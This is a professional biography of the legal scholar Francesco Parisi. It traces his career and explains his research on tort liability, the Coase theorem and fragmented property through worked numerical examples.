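# Francesco Parisi: A Professional Biography of the Law-and-Economics Scholar

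## Legal training in Rome and Berkeley, and first teaching posts (1982–1993)

Francesco Parisi (b. 1962) is an Italian legal scholar and economist. His 2026 CV lists two current chairs, one in law at the University of Minnesota and one in public economics at the University of Bologna. Much of his research is about who should bear the cost of accidents and how that choice changes what people do beforehand. Since 2021, he and his co-authors have asked the same questions about robots.

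His field, law and economics, is the study of legal rules through the incentives they create and the costs and benefits that follow. Traditional lawyers ask what a rule means and whether it covers the case at hand, while scholars of law and economics ask what people will do once they know the rule. In his 2019 award lecture in Tel Aviv, "Law and Economics as We Grow Younger", Parisi gave the example of drivers who stop for pedestrians. Some stop because they care about the pedestrian and others because they fear having to pay for an injury, and an onlooker cannot tell which is which. If the incentives are right, selfish drivers behave like kind ones. In the basic models of accident law, the right incentives are those that minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

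### Care, activity and the losses that remain

A tort is a wrongful harm, such as an injury in an accident, for which the victim can sue for compensation. Under a negligence rule, the person who caused the harm pays only if he took less than due care, the level of precaution the law requires. Under strict liability, he pays even if he was careful.

In 1993, Parisi wrote an entry for the *Digesto*, an Italian legal encyclopedia, on the Learned Hand formula, a well-known test of how much care is due. The formula comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is smaller than P × L, failing to take the precaution is negligent.

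Suppose a lorry driver is carrying a dangerous load, and an accident would cause a loss of 10,000. The chance of an accident is 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy, and a precaution costing 80 would cut it to 2%. The expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would then fall from 300 to 200. Because the precaution costs less than the 100 it saves, a driver who omits it is negligent.

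Each precaution's cost has to be compared with the reduction in expected harm that it brings. If a second measure costs 150 and lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 1.5%, it saves only 50, so it isn't worth taking. Comparing its cost with the whole remaining expected harm of 200 would wrongly justify it. The total of precaution costs and expected harm is 300 if the driver does nothing, 280 with the first measure and 380 with both. In economic models, due care is the level that minimizes this total, which here means taking only the first measure. Courts seldom have figures like these, and Hand used none for the barge, so in practice judges can use the formula to identify what to weigh but must do the weighing themselves.

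The same figures show what each rule does to the driver's choice:

| Rule | Driver's expected cost without the precaution | Driver's expected cost with the precaution | Victim's expected loss when the driver takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| Negligence | 300 | 80 | 200 |
| Strict liability | 300 | 280 | 0 |

With no liability, the driver saves 80 by being careless. Negligence and strict liability both make the precaution worth taking, but they differ in who bears the expected loss of 200 that remains after the driver has taken all the care the law requires. The burden of this remaining loss, called residual liability, falls on the victim under negligence and on the driver under strict liability.

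That difference matters because risk also depends on the activity level, which is how much a person does something risky, as distinct from how carefully. Suppose the lorry trip is worth 150 to the driver. Under negligence, a careful driver pays 80 for the precaution and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so he gains 70 and makes the trip. But the trip's full cost, including the remaining risk, is 280, so it leaves society 130 worse off. As long as he takes due care each time, the negligence rule gives him no reason to make fewer such trips. Under strict liability he would bear the full 280 and would not make the trip.

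A court could in principle call the trip itself negligent, but it would then have to know what each trip was worth to the person who made it, and courts rarely try to find out. Steven Shavell, the Harvard scholar whose 1980 model made the point central to the field, analyses levels of care and activity separately in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (online 2024), first for accidents that only the injurer can influence and then for those in which the victim's conduct also matters.

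The second kind is harder. A cyclist who can expect full compensation for every injury has little reason to ride carefully. The law can refuse compensation to careless victims, but a careful cyclist still has no reason to ride less often on roads full of lorries. Strict liability therefore fails to restrain the victim's activity, as negligence fails to restrain the injurer's, because only the party who bears the residual loss has a reason to hold back. *The Economics of Tort Law*, a 2003 survey by Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, starts from the similar problem that liability cannot give all the parties to an accident perfect incentives to take precautions, so lawmakers have to choose among imperfect rules. Much of Parisi's later work on accidents is about that choice.

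### Rome: the court, the thesis and the computer contract

Parisi studied law at the University of Rome "La Sapienza", graduating *summa cum laude* in 1985. From 1982 to 1987 he also belonged to Giurinform Studio, a research group at Italy's Supreme Court, the Corte di Cassazione. The earliest publications in his CV come from that work. They are seven notes from 1987 for the Court's database, summarising conflicts in the case law and trends among legal scholars. Sorting decisions and working out which reading of the law should prevail is ordinary work for a continental jurist.

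He also practised law between 1985 and 1987, as an associate in the Rome law office of Paolo Vitucci, a professor of private law, and as legal counsel to the Russian Orthodox Church in Italy. In 1986 and 1987 he occasionally advised the Bank of Italy.

Parisi wrote his degree thesis on the formation of contracts by computer, under the private-law scholar Natalino Irti. It became his first book, *Il contratto concluso mediante computer* ("The contract concluded by means of a computer"), a 140-page volume that the Padua publisher Cedam released in 1987.

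The legal question was how two parties reach a binding agreement when they communicate through a computer. In Italian law, a contract is formed by two declarations, an offer and an acceptance. Under the Civil Code, the contract exists from the moment the offeror learns of the acceptance, and the Code presumes that knowledge once the acceptance arrives at the offeror's address. These rules suit people who write letters, but if a machine sends the acceptance, someone has to decide whose declaration it is, when it has arrived, and whether the machine's owner is bound by a message that no one read before it was sent.

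The jurist Guido Alpa also noticed the subject. Clarizia (2019), in *Informatica e contratto*, credits him with introducing Italian readers, from the 1980s on, to new developments in "computer law" in the common-law countries. More than thirty years after the book, Clarizia's essay still addresses how to identify the parties to a contract made by computer. Irti argued in the late 1990s that many modern exchanges involve no real agreement, and the jurist Giorgio Oppo disputed this.

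The book's appendix reprints a June 1985 report by the Secretary-General of the United Nations, "Legal value of computer records". The report dealt with a practical obstacle to computerised trade, namely whether courts would accept computer records as evidence and what to do about laws that required paper and a signature. The appendix reflects the concern of the period, which was the validity and proof of transactions. The book seems to have little connection to the later robot papers, which concern physical accidents and start from tort law.

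### Berkeley: the reasonable person and the wrong classroom

In 1987 Parisi went to the University of California at Berkeley on a Fulbright scholarship. He earned an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, in 1988 and a J.S.D., the American research doctorate in law, in 1990. From 1988 to 1991 he also held a fellowship from Italy's National Research Council. While studying for the two degrees, he was an associate editor of two student-run journals, first *International Tax & Business Lawyer* and then *Ecology Law Quarterly*.

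Parisi wrote his doctoral dissertation, a work of comparative law and legal history, under the supervision of James Gordley. It traced the idea of negligence, and in particular how courts through the ages had treated people who were clumsier or much more skilled than average. The law usually measures care against a "reasonable man" of ordinary abilities.

The lorry example shows what is at stake, though Parisi was then approaching the matter as a historian. A low-skilled driver might have to spend 120 instead of 80 on the first precaution. It still saves only 100, so given his own costs, it would be reasonable for him to leave it out. But a court that applies the average standard will find him negligent if he does, so he will spend 120 to avoid an expected bill of 300, and society will lose 20. If he cannot meet the standard at any price, he pays for every accident he causes, and the negligence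 rule works as strict liability for him.

The average standard can also require too little of an expert. Suppose the second precaution, which costs an ordinary driver 150 and saves 50, would cost an expert only 30. It would be worth taking, but the standard does not require it. Defenders of the average standard usually argue that courts cannot cheaply measure each defendant's abilities, and that excusing the unskilled would weaken their reasons to learn or to leave the driving to others. Comparing costs and savings does not settle whether that is a good enough reason to hold people to a level they cannot reach, because the question is partly one of fairness.

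Parisi published two works from this research in 1990. The first was the book *Liability for Negligence and Judicial Discretion*, from the University of California Press, which had a second edition in 1992. It appeared in the year of his doctorate and covers much the same subject, so it is probably the dissertation or closely related to it. The discretion in the title arises because no statute can fix in advance what care every situation requires, so a judge has to decide it after the accident. The second was a long article in Italian, in the *Rivista di diritto civile*, on developments in the "subjective element" of the English and American tort of negligence, the part of the test that concerns the wrongdoer's own mind and capacities.

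By his own account, Parisi turned to economics by accident in the last year of his doctorate. He had missed the first meeting of a seminar on legal philosophy, arrived fifteen minutes late for the next, and sat down in the wrong class. Too embarrassed to leave, he stayed for the hour. The course was "Tort Theory and Policy", which Daniel Rubinfeld and Steve Sugarman taught together. The equations on the blackboard came from Shavell's 1980 model of care and activity, and Parisi had never seen anyone use mathematics to study the effect of legal rules. He asked Gordley for permission to take the course instead of the philosophy seminar, and Gordley agreed with some reluctance.

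Parisi told this story in a speech some thirty years later, at an event where the president of the European Association of Law and Economics had asked him to be entertaining, so it has probably gained some polish. The course was also less foreign to him than the story suggests, because he was already writing about negligence, although the method was new to him. Gordley sent him to Robert Cooter, the central figure of law and economics at Berkeley, and Cooter asked whether he would be willing to take a doctorate in economics.

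By then Parisi had secured a post in Rome, as assistant professor of private law in the political science department of La Sapienza. Such positions were scarce, especially for someone so young. He went back to take it up and discussed the matter with three senior scholars, Pietro Rescigno, Vitucci and Irti. Three days later he asked for unpaid leave, and he later resigned. The rest of his career depended on this decision to give up a secure place in Italian private law and become a student again. The CV does not list the post among his appointments, so the lecture is the only evidence for it here.

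### Teaching at Berkeley and in Louisiana

Berkeley's law school made the return possible by hiring him as a lecturer for 1990–1991. He taught private international law, the rules that determine which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. His course replaced one by Herma Hill Kay, who was on leave. While teaching, he began graduate work in economics, which he finished at another university in 1998.

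The change soon showed in his publications. In 1991 he published "Interpretazione giuridica ed analisi economica: il teorema di Coase trenta anni dopo" (Legal interpretation and economic analysis: the Coase theorem thirty years later) in the *Rivista critica del diritto privato*. The theorem, which goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient arrangement regardless of who has the legal right. The article is the first publication in his CV with economic analysis in its title, and he wrote it in Italian for lawyers trained as he had been. Also in 1991, he and Paolo F. Ricci published a review essay on environmental policy in *Ecology Law Quarterly*.

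Also in 1991, Parisi became an assistant professor at Louisiana State University's Law Center, where he stayed until 1993. That year he was also a founding member of the American Law and Economics Association. Louisiana suited a lawyer trained in Rome better than most American states would have, because its private law rests on a civil code in the French and Spanish tradition. To fill gaps in his training, he attended an economics institute for law professors at Dartmouth in 1992 and took basic and advanced courses in quantitative methods in 1993. The Law & Economics Center of George Mason University ran the 1993 courses, and George Mason hired him the same year.

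## George Mason and Milan: economics degrees and main fields of research (1993–2006)

Parisi joined George Mason University's law school, in Virginia, as an associate professor in 1993 and became a full professor there in 1998. From 2002 to 2006 he directed its Law & Economics Program and, according to his CV, also held a chair in private law at the University of Milan. The Milan chair was a full professorship *per chiara fama*, which Italian universities award for distinction, outside the ordinary competition. He had given up a junior post in the same field in Rome some twelve years before taking the chair.

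Parisi earned his economics degrees while teaching law. He received an M.A. from Berkeley in 1995, with fields in law and economics and in the economics of institutions. In 1998 he received a Ph.D. from George Mason, where he was already employed and was promoted that year. His doctoral fields were law and economics and public choice theory.

Public choice theory studies politics by assuming that voters, legislators and officials pursue their own ends, much as buyers and sellers do. Suppose a tariff costs each of ten million households 5 a year and brings each of a hundred producers 300,000. The households together lose 50 million and the producers gain 30 million. The tariff may well pass anyway, because every producer will gladly pay a lobbyist, while no household will spend a day fighting over 5. George Mason was a natural place to learn this, because James Buchanan, one of the field's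 founders, taught there. From 1999 to 2006 Parisi was deputy director of a program in economics and law at the center named after Buchanan.

### The Coase theorem in markets and politics

The Coase theorem, the subject of Parisi's 1991 article, predicts an efficient result whoever holds the legal right, as long as bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a factory's smoke does 100 of damage to a laundry, and a filter would cost 60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because paying for the damage would cost more. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry pays it between 60 and 100 to install the filter. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays for it. But if the factory has the right and the transaction costs (those of finding the other side, agreeing and enforcing the deal) exceed 40, the laundry gains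 nothing by bargaining and the smoke continues.

*Political Coase Theorem* (Parisi 2003) applied the argument to voting, with voting rules in place of legal rules and whichever coalition forms first in place of the initial allocation of rights. Majority coalitions can be unstable. If three people divide 100 by majority vote, two can take 50 each, but the third can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and the person now left out can break that deal in the same way. Parisi showed that a single, stable outcome exists if all voters can bargain over the majority's policy and enforce their agreements.

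When voters have similar preferences centered on different ideal policies, this outcome is the "center of mass" of their positions. Suppose three villagers want to spend 0, 3 and 9 on a road, and each one's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the sum they want and the sum chosen. A majority vote would settle on 3, the middle position. Moving to 4 would raise the first two villagers' dissatisfaction by 7 and 1 and lower the third's by 11, so the third could compensate them and still gain. Bargaining would stop at 4, the average of the three positions, because no further move would reduce total dissatisfaction. It leads to a different result from a simple vote because it takes account of how strongly people feel.

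Parisi ended the article with the practical limits of this ideal. Large groups struggle to act together, and representatives may not bargain in the interest of the people they represent. Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002) that those in power cannot bind their own future actions, because no outside body can hold them to a promise. A government paid today to lower a tax can raise it again tomorrow. Acemoglu was not replying to Parisi, but his argument undercuts the assumption behind Parisi's result, that political bargains can be enforced.

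Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, objected to both men's use of the term for politics without transaction costs. He takes the theorem to show that when resources do not reach their best use, transaction costs are the reason. The 535 members of the US Congress and well-placed lobbyists can bargain with one another at low transaction cost, but the public cannot, even though the resulting laws bind everyone. The disagreement is partly about a label, since Parisi did discuss the obstacles. Still, Holcombe's version is the more useful guide to real legislatures, where most of the people affected take no part in the bargaining.

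Parisi later qualified the idea himself. In *Politics with(out) Coase*, Parisi and Luppi (2012) concluded that bargaining over several issues at once almost inevitably creates externalities, which are effects the bargainers don't take into account. Voting on each issue separately can reduce them.

### Fragmented property and the anticommons

In *Entropy in Property* (2002), Parisi argued that property is easier to divide than to reunite. The title borrows from physics, where entropy tends to increase and reversing it takes energy. An owner can sell the hunting rights, the mineral rights and a strip of the land in three simple deals. Anyone who later wants to reunite them has to negotiate with all three buyers, and each can hold out for a high price because the plan fails without his agreement.

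His most vivid example is the end of feudalism in France. Feudal law had burdened land with layers of rights and duties. In August 1789 the nobles and clergy renounced some of their privileges, but peasants could free their land from the remaining fees only by paying the lord a lump sum, generally 20 to 25 times the yearly amount, which they could not afford. The revolutionaries finally had to use force to remove the burdens that centuries of private grants had placed on land, abolishing the fees without compensation.

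Parisi read several old legal rules as defenses against this drift. Many countries recognize only a closed list of property rights (*numerus clausus*). Two neighbors who invent a new kind of right over land can bind each other by contract, but not a later buyer. A co-owner can usually force a division or a sale. Parisi hypothesized that such rules produce roughly what owners would have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing.

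Some of the history fits Parisi's theory less well. The French code of 1804 and the Italian code of 1865 did not allow owners to split land into surface and underground layers, but people did it anyway, and Italy's 1942 code accepted surface rights. Parisi answered that such splits rarely involve more than two layers, so they do little harm. That is reasonable, but a theory that can explain both a ban and its repeal is hard to test. Bernard Rudden, a critic of the closed list whom Parisi cited, rejected the common defense that buyers could not find out about unusual rights. A working land register could reveal them.

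Fragmentation is especially harmful when several owners can each stop the others from using a resource. In this situation, called an anticommons, the resource is underused, whereas in a tragedy of the commons it is overused because nobody can keep the others out. The legal scholar Michael Heller popularized the term "anticommons" with the example of Moscow storefronts that stood empty because too many bodies could forbid their use.

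Parisi modeled the idea with the economist Norbert Schulz and the legal scholar Ben Depoorter in *Symmetry and Asymmetry in Property* (2003). In their example, a restaurant needs permits from two agencies, one concerned with fire and the other with hygiene. Each agency chooses how strict to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agencies choose levels y₁ and y₂, the first agency's payoff is (1 − y₁ − y₂) × y₁. The term in brackets represents the restaurants that still apply, and the last term represents the agency's concern with quality. Each agency chooses 1/3 when they act separately, for a total of 2/3, compared with a total of 1/2 if they acted together.

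The same formula, scaled up by 12, works for prices. Suppose demand is 12 minus the price and there are no costs. A single owner charges 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. If a buyer instead needs permission from two owners and each charges 3, the buyer still pays 6 and each owner earns 18. But if one owner raises his price to 4, sales drop to 5 and he earns 20, while the other's income falls to 15. Neither takes the other's loss into account, so prices settle only when both charge 4. The buyer then pays 8, only 4 units sell, and joint profit is 32, which leaves both buyers and owners worse off than under a single owner.

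A commons has the same structure, but with rights to use in place of rights to exclude. Each herder who adds a cow ignores the grass it takes from the others. According to Parisi and colleagues, the two cases differ in how hard it is to put the rights back together.

The two owners could recover the lost 4 by agreeing on a total price of 6, and the Coase theorem predicts that they would if transaction costs were low. The model assumes they do not bargain. Its authors considered this realistic for most fragmented property, though less so for joint owners, who make a single sale and divide the proceeds. The assumption is questionable with only two owners but becomes more plausible as the number grows.

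### Accidents: sharing losses and answering for others

Dari Mattiacci and Parisi justified tort law on the ground that it has to supply incentives when people cannot agree on precautions beforehand, as with a driver and a cyclist he later hits. Negligence and strict liability both leave the whole residual loss with one party. In *Comparative Causation* (2004), Parisi and Vincy Fon studied a rule under which a careful injurer and a careful victim share that loss in proportion to how much each contributed to the accident. Fon, an economist at George Washington University, became one of Parisi's most frequent co-authors.

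The idea dates back at least to 1625, when the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reported that many nations divided the damage when neither side was negligent. Later jurists dropped the practice, and the French and German codes tied liability to fault. The Dutch supreme court returned to causation in environmental cases in the 1980s. In a 1996 speech Guido Calabresi, a pioneer of the economics of accidents, recommended the subject to researchers.

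Parisi and Fon began with a pure version, in which fault plays no part. The lorry driver from the earlier example can spend 80 to cut expected harm from 300 to 200. If he bears half of any loss, the precaution saves him only 50, so he omits it. In the full model, taking care also reduces a party's share of the loss, but not by enough to correct the problem. Both parties still take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, because each expects the other to bear part of the loss.

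Their second version keeps the negligence test. A party who is solely at fault pays everything, and the two share the loss only if both were careful or both careless. With a careful cyclist, a careless driver now expects to pay 300. A careful one expects to pay 180, made up of 80 for the precaution and half of the remaining 200. Care is worthwhile again. The trip worth 150 to him, which he would have made under ordinary negligence, no longer is. But the cyclist can now expect half of his loss back, so he has less reason to ride sparingly. The paper compares four rules:

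| Rule | Care by both parties | Injurer's activity | Victim's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with no compensation for careless victims | Optimal | Optimal | Far too much |
| Negligence | Optimal | Far too much | Optimal |
| Pure comparative causation | Too little | Somewhat too much | Somewhat too much |
| Comparative causation with negligence | Optimal or too little | Somewhat too much | Somewhat too much |

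Whether two moderate excesses are better than one large one depends on the activities. Sharing also costs more to administer, since courts have to weigh causes even when nobody was at fault. Parisi and Fon thought this explained why the rule had survived mainly where losses were large, as in ship collisions and pollution. They also thought the rule useful where the parties are risk-averse and cannot buy insurance.

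They were less sure about care. A careful party still bears part of the loss, so they concluded that whether care is its best choice may depend on what the other side does. *Comparative Causation – A Re-examination*, which reviews their propositions, reaches the opposite conclusion for a combination of negligence and causation.

On the lorry figures, the difference may matter little in practice. If the cyclist is careful, the driver should be too, because he would pay 280 rather than 300 even if he bore the whole residual loss. If both are careless, expected harm is 400 and the driver bears a tenth of it, so spending 80 on care would save him only 40. But the cyclist then faces the other 360 and has a strong reason to ride carefully, which makes the driver's precaution worth taking again. Care is therefore not always the driver's best reply, but on these numbers both parties end up careful.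 In *The Efficiency of Comparative Causation*, Parisi and Singh (2010) acknowledged that earlier work had not established that the rule was compatible with efficiency, and showed that parties can share losses and still have the right incentives for care.

These rules work only if the injurer can pay. If the lorry driver owns just 1,000, his expected loss from a 3% chance of an accident is 30 instead of 300, and he will not spend 80 to reduce the risk. The law can respond by making his employer answer for him (vicarious liability), holding another party secondarily liable, or requiring insurance. In *The Cost of Delegated Control*, Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi (2002; journal version 2003) treated all three as ways of having private parties supervise injurers who cannot pay or who disappear. They asked who bears the cost of this supervision and how it affects precautions under different liability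 rules.

The lorry figures, which are not from their model, show why the liability rule matters. Suppose the employer also pays for the precaution. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 300 if the driver is careless and 280 if he is careful, so it will spend up to 20 on supervising him. That is also the most that supervision is worth to society. If the employer is liable only for the driver's negligence, it expects to pay 300 if he is careless and 80 if he is careful, so it will spend up to 220. Dari-Mattiacci and Parisi used their own analysis to explain why legal systems tend to pair particular standards of liability with particular forms of delegated control.

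*Beyond Master-Servant*, a critique of vicarious liability, argues that the doctrine also gives firms a reason to give up direct control over the people who work for them, since firms are liable for harm done by their employees but not by independent contractors. This incentive exists even where direct control would be the efficient way to prevent accidents.

### How laws are made

Research on liability rules can identify a better rule, but public choice theory gives reasons to doubt that lawmakers will adopt it. In *The Economics of Lawmaking*, Parisi and Fon (2009) brought together research on this problem, much of it begun in the George Mason years. They compared the strengths and limits of four sources of law: legislation, court decisions, custom, and agreements such as treaties.

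One question in legislation is how specific a law should be. A speed limit of 50 takes more work to set than a duty to drive reasonably, but it is easier to apply. The vaguer duty leaves more to the courts and adapts better to unusual cases. Timing involves a similar trade-off. A legislature that acts early may lock in the wrong rule, while one that waits leaves the problem unaddressed. The authors also considered whether a law should be local or uniform across a larger territory.

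Courts rule only on the disputes that people bring to them, so litigants' choices can shift the law over time. Parisi and Fon's chapters on adjudication also compare two kinds of precedent. In common-law countries a single decision by a higher court can bind later judges. Under *jurisprudence constante*, a civil-law doctrine also known in Louisiana, where Parisi had taught, only a consistent line of decisions carries weight.

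The last two parts of the book cover custom and treaties. Custom forms when people or states follow a practice and come to regard it as binding. A state that joins a treaty may enter a reservation that exempts it from one of the duties. Under the principle of reciprocity, the other parties are then excused from the same duty toward that state. This deters reservations by states that need the others to perform the duty, but not by states that have little to gain from it.

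## Minnesota and Bologna: chairs, editing and the study of residual liability (since 2006)

In 2006 Parisi left George Mason and Milan for a professorship of law at the University of Minnesota and a chair in public economics at the University of Bologna. He still holds both posts. At Minnesota he has been the Oppenheimer Wolff and Donnelly Professor of Law since 2008, and he has co-directed the university's Institute for Law and Economics since he arrived. The Bologna chair, like the earlier one in Milan, is a full professorship *per chiara fama*. It was in the Department of Economics until 2022 and has since been in the Department of Sociology and Business Law.

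Older notes on Parisi often get details of his career wrong. The biography on his University of Bologna staff page still places him in the Department of Economics, although the heading above it gives his current department. It also dates his Minnesota post to 2007 and lists as current an editorship that ended in 2024. His 2026 CV is more reliable on all three points.

In 2008 he became founding director of the Bologna Center for Law and Economics, which began with a $200,000 grant from the Microsoft Foundation. He remained a co-director until 2022.

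The European Association of Law and Economics gave Parisi its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2018. He told the audience in Tel Aviv that the association had just decided to announce the award in even-numbered years and have the winner lecture the year after, which explains why some accounts say 2019. Earlier winners included Calabresi in 2004 and Cooter in 2011. Parisi had already won research prizes from Berkeley (2004), Minnesota (2007) and the Latin American and Caribbean Law and Economics Association (2009).

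In *Laudatio*, the association's tribute, the Hamburg scholar Hans-Bernd Schaefer praised Parisi for never treating law as an appendix of economics. He knew of nobody else in Italy with *chiara fama* chairs in two disciplines. He also praised Parisi's habit of working in teams. European legal scholars seldom write together, but most of Parisi's papers have co-authors, among them mathematical economists such as Fon and lawyers from other fields. The prize committee, whose letter Schaefer quoted, wrote that Parisi had done much to spread the subject through handbook articles and edited collections. Because a laudatio is meant to praise, and this one appeared in a journal that Parisi then edited, it is better evidence of what colleagues valued in him than of how far his work changed the field.

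### Journals and reference works

Parisi edited his first journal, *International Legal Theory*, from 1994 to 2001. He then ran the *Supreme Court Economic Review* from 2002 to 2008 and, as founding editor, the *Review of Law and Economics* from 2004 to 2024. As editor he chose referees and decided which papers to print, and as founder of the *Review* he also had a say in what counted as part of the subject. Those choices carried more weight once the *Review* became the European association's official journal.

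He has been an associate editor of the *International Review of Law and Economics* since 1998 and has sat on the board of the *American Journal of Comparative Law* since 1994.

Parisi has also edited collections of reprinted articles. With Richard Posner, the American judge and scholar who did much to make the economic analysis of law famous, he edited the three-volume *Law and Economics* (1997), *Economic Foundations of Private Law* (2002) and the two-volume *The Coase Theorem* (2013). With Tom Ginsburg and Pier Giuseppe Monateri he edited the four-volume *Classics in Comparative Law* (2014). Such collections gather articles scattered across decades of journals, and newcomers tend to take the selection as a guide to what matters, which gives the editors some power over the canon. *The Coase Theorem* includes an article by Parisi and Luppi and an encyclopedia entry by Parisi alone.

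Parisi was general editor of the three-volume *Oxford Handbook of Law and Economics* (2017), which includes a volume on private and commercial law. He was also the sole author of *The Language of Law and Economics* (2013), a dictionary that the field needs because half its readers trained as lawyers and the other half as economists.

### Splitting the loss between careful parties

In 1965 Calabresi imagined an accident involving a pedestrian, a cyclist and a car, with nobody at fault. He proposed dividing the cost among the three activities and charging more to those that cause more frequent and more severe accidents. In his 1996 speech he, by then a federal judge, complained that courts and scholars had ignored the idea for thirty years. Many economists had assumed that splitting losses would make people careless.

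Parisi's papers with Fon and Singh had tied each party's share of the loss to its causal contribution. *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) dropped causation and treated the share as a number that lawmakers can set. A party who is solely at fault still bears the whole loss. If both parties are careful, the injurer bears a fraction σ (sigma) and the victim bears the rest. The paper examined the effects of setting σ between 0, which is negligence, and 1, which is strict liability.

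The split protects a driver only while he takes due care, as in Parisi and Fon's rule with a negligence test. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, both parties take due care whatever the split. One condition is that neither party's activity level depends on how careful the other is.

Where the conditions fail, they suggested lowering the legal standard to the care a party would choose if he bore the entire loss. A party who falls below that standard bears the entire loss, so he gains nothing by taking less care.

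The split does change how much each party drives or rides. The driver keeps adding trips as long as another trip is worth more to him than his share of the harm it adds. If his share rises, he makes fewer trips, and the cyclist, whose share falls, rides more.

Suppose each further lorry trip adds 20 to expected harm and each further bicycle ride adds 10. Suppose also that each trip or ride, after the cost of care, is worth 2 less than the one before. A driver who bears none of the loss stops only when a trip is worth nothing to him. By then he has made ten trips that were worth less than the harm they added. They fell short by 10 on average, so society has lost 100. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

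| Driver's share of the residual loss | Excess trips | Excess rides | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (negligence) | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 31.25 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 100% (strict liability) | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues derived a formula for the injurer's best share in cases of this kind. If one more unit of the injurer's activity adds harm *a*, and one more unit of the victim's adds harm *b*, the injurer should bear *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²). Here that is 400/500, or 80%.

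The squares are there because halving a party's excess activity cuts the waste to a quarter, since the trips he gives up first are the ones whose benefits fell furthest short of their costs. Two moderate excesses can therefore create less waste than one large one. The gain over strict liability is small in this example, though, and an equal split does worse than strict liability because the shares don't fit the risks.

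They also tried to explain why courts rarely split such losses. Two motorists don't know in advance whose car will be damaged if they collide. If each is equally likely to be the victim, each expects to bear half of the residual loss under negligence, under strict liability and under any split. The legal rule then has no effect on how much they drive. In *Double-Edged Torts*, Luppi, Parisi and Pi (2016) modeled this uncertainty and reached a similar conclusion.

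When a driver's chances of being the injurer or the victim are unequal, the rule matters again, but its effect can be counterintuitive. Suppose driver A is the injurer in a third of accidents, and lawmakers want A to bear two thirds of the expected loss. If they make injurers pay two thirds of each loss, A's expected share is only four ninths. A's share reaches two thirds if careful injurers pay nothing, because A is the victim in two thirds of accidents.

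Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues concluded that splitting losses may be desirable in principle but is often unnecessary in practice. That is plausible for motorists but not for a factory and its neighbors, who know their roles in advance. Ship collisions, where sharing survived, are harder for the theory to explain, because two ships are in much the same position as two motorists. Sharing may have survived there because it reduces risk. A split leaves the average burden unchanged but spares either side from bearing the whole of a large loss.

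### When to split and when to choose one side

The 2014 paper showed that a split could work. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) asked when lawmakers should use one. They started from Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places the loss on whoever can avoid accidents at the lowest cost. They divided it into six considerations and referred readers to a 2013 work by Parisi, apparently the dictionary, for fuller definitions.

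The first factor in allocating the residual loss is how risky each party's activity is. If one party's activity is far more dangerous than the other's, that party should bear the whole loss, whether it is the injurer, such as a firm transporting explosives, or the victim, such as a weak skier on the hardest slope. When the two activities are about equally risky, Carbonara and colleagues favored splitting the loss.

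They applied the same reasoning to the value of each party's activity. The loss should fall on the party whose activity society can more easily do without, so a doctor driving to see patients has a better claim to protection than someone driving to distribute advertisements. If the activities are about equally valuable, the parties should again share the loss.

These two considerations often conflict. In the authors' example, a truck and a car collide in bad weather although both drivers were careful, and only the car is damaged. The truck's journey is worth more to society but creates more risk. Trucks would be on the road too much under negligence, and cars would be on the road too much under strict liability. Splitting the loss restrains both, which is the authors' most persuasive argument for it.

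The fourth consideration is how the activities combine. Moderate amounts of chemical pollution and noise may do less harm than a large amount of either one, so it makes sense to give both polluters a reason to cut back. But when pedestrians and cyclists share a trail, the danger comes from the mixture, so it can be better to put the whole loss on one group to encourage it to go elsewhere. A shooting range is the extreme example, since nobody should be walking there.

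The fifth is scale. A split works best when each extra unit of an activity is worth less than the last, because both sides can then give up their least valuable units. If one side's activity becomes more valuable as it grows, the other side should bear the loss.

The last is the ability to bear risk. When both parties fear large losses, splitting the loss acts as mutual insurance, and unlike an ordinary policy, it does not weaken the incentive to take care. When a large company can absorb a loss more easily than its customers, the authors would leave the loss with the company.

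Carbonara and colleagues thought that the best rule lay between negligence and strict liability in many cases, perhaps most. The fourth consideration makes that doubtful. Many accidents are encounters, in which one party's activity is dangerous only because the other party is there. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues regarded this as usual in real life. The 2016 analysis supports all-or-nothing rules most strongly in these cases, at least when the interaction is strong, but the formula behind the table leaves them out.

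The authors doubted that lawmakers could measure all six factors, and they saw this difficulty as a reason for splitting. The figures in the table support this view. A court that cannot tell which activity is riskier and picks a side at random costs society 62.5 on average, midway between 100 and 25. An equal split costs 31.25 whichever activity is riskier.

In theory, making the injurer pay the full loss as a fine while the victim receives nothing works better than any split of the loss. Each then bears the full loss, so neither has a reason to overdo the activity. Carbonara and colleagues rejected this rule because it offends most people's sense of justice and leaves victims with no reason to sue.

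They also suggested studying how the allocation of residual losses affects the development of safer technology. In both papers the loss stays between injurer and victim, whereas the later work on robots shifts it to a third party, the manufacturer, as Parisi explained in *Liability or No Liability?* (2023).

### Do injurers and victims take the same care?

All these models assume that people respond equally to the risk of paying for someone else's injury and to the risk of suffering an uncompensated loss of the same size. If victims were more cautious than injurers, lawmakers could get more care by leaving losses with victims.

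Parisi tested the assumption with Alice Guerra, whose Bologna doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economic Analysis of Tort Law* (2015), he had supervised. Their paper *Injurers versus Victims* (2022) reported a laboratory experiment they ran at the University of Valencia in the 2017–2018 academic year. Half of the 200 participants made decisions, and the other half were passive partners.

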